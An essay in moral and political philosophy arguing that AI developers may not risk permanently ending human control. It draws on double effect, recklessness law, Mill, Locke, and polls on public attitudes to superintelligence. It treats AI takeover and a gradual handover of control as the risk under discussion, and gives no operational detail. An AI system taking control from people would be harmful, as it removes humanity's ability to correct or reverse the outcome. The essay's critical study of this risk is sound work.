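Suppose two companies build identical AI systems, each with a 5 percent chance of permanently ending human control. The directors of one company hope this will happen, while the directors of the other fear it but want the profits and the new medicines. The two systems are equally dangerous to everyone else.

Under a traditional principle often traced to Thomas Aquinas, the difference in intention matters. A pilot may sometimes bomb a weapons factory knowing that the explosion will kill a few people nearby, but he may not bomb those people in order to frighten the rest. He still needs a good enough reason to bomb the factory, and the deaths must be in proportion to it. So the directors who fear replacement avoid one objection, but they still have to justify the risk. Judith Jarvis Thomson denied that intention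 affects whether an act is permissible. On her view, if a dying patient needs a dangerous dose of morphine for her pain, the doctor may give it even if he hopes that she will die.

Criminal law also gives little weight to good intentions. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, treats killing someone knowingly as murder, just like killing on purpose. It also treats people as reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A developer who foresees replacement as a real possibility can't escape blame by saying it hoped for something else. It has to show that the risk was small enough, or the reason for taking it good enough.

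Thierer's test depends only on harm, so in principle a company that hoped for replacement would enjoy the same default as any other. But its intentions would still be evidence about the danger, because a developer that wants AI to take over has less reason to build a reliable off switch or to use it. In October 2026, Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took him to mean that AI should replace our species. If a developer did mean this, regulators should ask for stronger evidence that its systems stay under control.

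### Can a freedom to experiment include ending everyone's experiments?

Mill refused to recognize contracts of slavery because a person who sells himself gives up the very freedom that was the reason for letting him decide. "The principle of freedom", he wrote, does not require that anyone should be "free not to be free". We can make a similar argument against a liberty to replace humanity:

1. Advocates of permissionless innovation defend a freedom to experiment that everyone shares.
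2. A freedom that everyone shares can't include a right to take that freedom from everyone else.
3. Anyone who replaced humanity would take it from everyone else.
4. So the freedom to experiment does not include a right to replace humanity.

This argument is stronger than Mill's in one way. A man who sells himself into slavery gives up only his own freedom, and some libertarians, including Nozick, think he should be allowed to do so. A developer that replaced humanity would also give up other people's freedom, which hardly any libertarian defends.

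A successionist might reply that the freedom to experiment would survive because AI systems would go on experimenting, perhaps much better than we do. But the freedom belongs to the people who have it, so they would lose it. If a chess club replaced all its members with stronger players, the chess would improve, but the old members would still have lost their places.

A better reply is that lawful inventions have always closed off options for good. Farming ended hunting and gathering as a way of life across most of the world. The steel plow destroyed most of the American tallgrass prairie. Cars reshaped cities so that many people now can't get to work without one. The inventors didn't ask everyone whose choices they were limiting, and if they had needed to, we might still not have the plow. If a shared freedom excludes every invention that permanently takes options away from others, it excludes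 most important inventions.

This reply shows that the second step needs a limit. It can't rule out taking away particular options, since almost everything we do takes some away from somebody. The car took away some options, but people could still ban it from a city center, build a railway or invent something better. Replacement would end everyone's ability to make such choices. The closest precedents for permanently destroying a people's ability to govern itself are conquests, such as the British destruction of Aboriginal society in Tasmania, and few people now think any liberty covered those.

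Another reply is that most developers don't intend to replace humanity and create only a chance of doing so. Almost anything we do might have a tiny chance of contributing to a disaster, so the self-defeat argument can't rule out every act that carries such a chance. On its own, it rules out replacing humanity deliberately or going ahead when replacement is practically certain.

For smaller risks, the argument shows that the usual reason for trusting the developer is missing, because nobody could correct this mistake afterwards. The developer may still be able to justify the risk, but it isn't entitled to the benefit of the doubt.

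### What agreement would be enough

If developers need permission, they have to get it from someone. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers included Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold:

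- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"; and
- "strong public buy-in".

The signers put the burden of proof on whoever wants to lift the ban. They ask for both scientific and public agreement because scientists know more about whether a system is safe and the public has to live with the result. Neither condition requires unanimity, but the signers didn't say how many scientists make a broad consensus or how strong public support has to be, so governments would have to settle both before anyone could apply the test. A plan for AI to take over could not meet the conditions, however popular it was, because the system must be controllable. A slow handover might still be allowed, since people can give away their decisions one at a time to systems they could in principle control.

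Opinion polls suggest that the public has not agreed to anything like replacement. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll of Americans by the Associated Press and the research center NORC on the pace of AI and priorities for the government. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll on threats to human survival. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) covers a survey by the firm Public First for Politico. Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026) discusses a Blue Rose Research survey about the futures that AI companies describe as success.

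| Poll | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | The speed of AI development | "Too fast" 64%, "about right" 27%, "too slow" 8% |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | How important it is for the government to keep AI under human control | "Extremely" or "very" important, about 80% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | AI as a potential threat to human survival | Concerned, 73% |
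| Public First, in Blaze Media, 2,064 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant risk 20%, moderate risk 26% |
| Public First, in Blaze Media | Whether to pause AI development | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
| Blue Rose, in Teslo, just over 2,000 adults | Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | Reject it, 59% |
| Blue Rose, in Teslo | Who should make major decisions | Humans should make all of them, 68% |
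| Blue Rose, in Teslo | Pushing a button to stop AI from advancing | Would push it, 58% |

Since 59 percent reject a world run by superintelligent AI, at most 41 percent could accept one, and some of those are probably undecided. That is not strong public buy-in. Mousicos (2026) likewise reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI.

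But the polls don't show that most Americans want AI to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people want to slow its development without stopping it, and that they are optimistic about scientific advances. That is hard to reconcile with the 58 percent who told Blue Rose that they would push the button, so the answers probably depend a lot on the question. In the Politico survey, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48 percent wanted a pause, so at least 15 percent saw such a risk and still didn't choose a pause. Perhaps some of them think the benefits are worth the risk, or doubt that a pause would help.

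Even a favorable poll would be weak evidence of consent. A tenant who tells a pollster that she might like to move hasn't given up her lease. All these polls also surveyed only Americans, who make up about 4 percent of the people superintelligence would affect.

Some people building AI also reject replacement. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he called it "lazy" to think that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to make it safe. He wanted technology that gives all humans "greater agency and empowerment". ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026)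 reproduces a later post in which he wrote that "this path is not inevitable".

Wang contradicts Sutton, and he is well placed to know whether a large company could choose differently. But he didn't say that Meta would stop. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, complained that Wang proposed no alternative. According to Common Dreams, Fithian wanted an immediate halt to training new frontier models and a deal with China. Common Dreams also reported that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would prohibit superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place.

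Developers can object that unanimous consent is impossible, since many of the people affected are infants and some adults would refuse any offer. The stalemates Hansson described are a good argument against requiring unanimity for ordinary risks. But the fact that consent is impossible to get doesn't by itself permit us to go ahead without it. For example, a ship's captain who can't get all 3,000 passengers to agree to a detour through pack ice should keep to the route they booked.

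A reasonable rule would require more agreement for decisions that take more away. A legislature could accept a system's small risk on behalf of the public if independent experts have examined it, as legislatures do for nuclear power stations. An agreement between countries would be better, since the danger crosses borders, and it would also keep the most optimistic developer from deciding alone. A legislature should also weigh the risks of waiting, but voters can reverse a decision to wait.

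No vote could authorize a permanent transfer of control to AI systems. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that nobody can give a government more power over himself than he has, and that a legislature can therefore never have a right to destroy or enslave its people. A majority may tax the minority to build a bridge, but it may not sell them into slavery. By the same reasoning, a majority could let AI systems run the railways or the tax office as long as people could take the job back, since that would be ordinary delegation.

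A slow handover is the hardest case for consent, because people may agree to every step without ever agreeing to the result. Voters may be happy, for example, to let an AI system draft their town's budget. To keep such choices reversible, a legislature could require banks, courts and armies to be able to run without their AI systems, and to practice doing so every few years.
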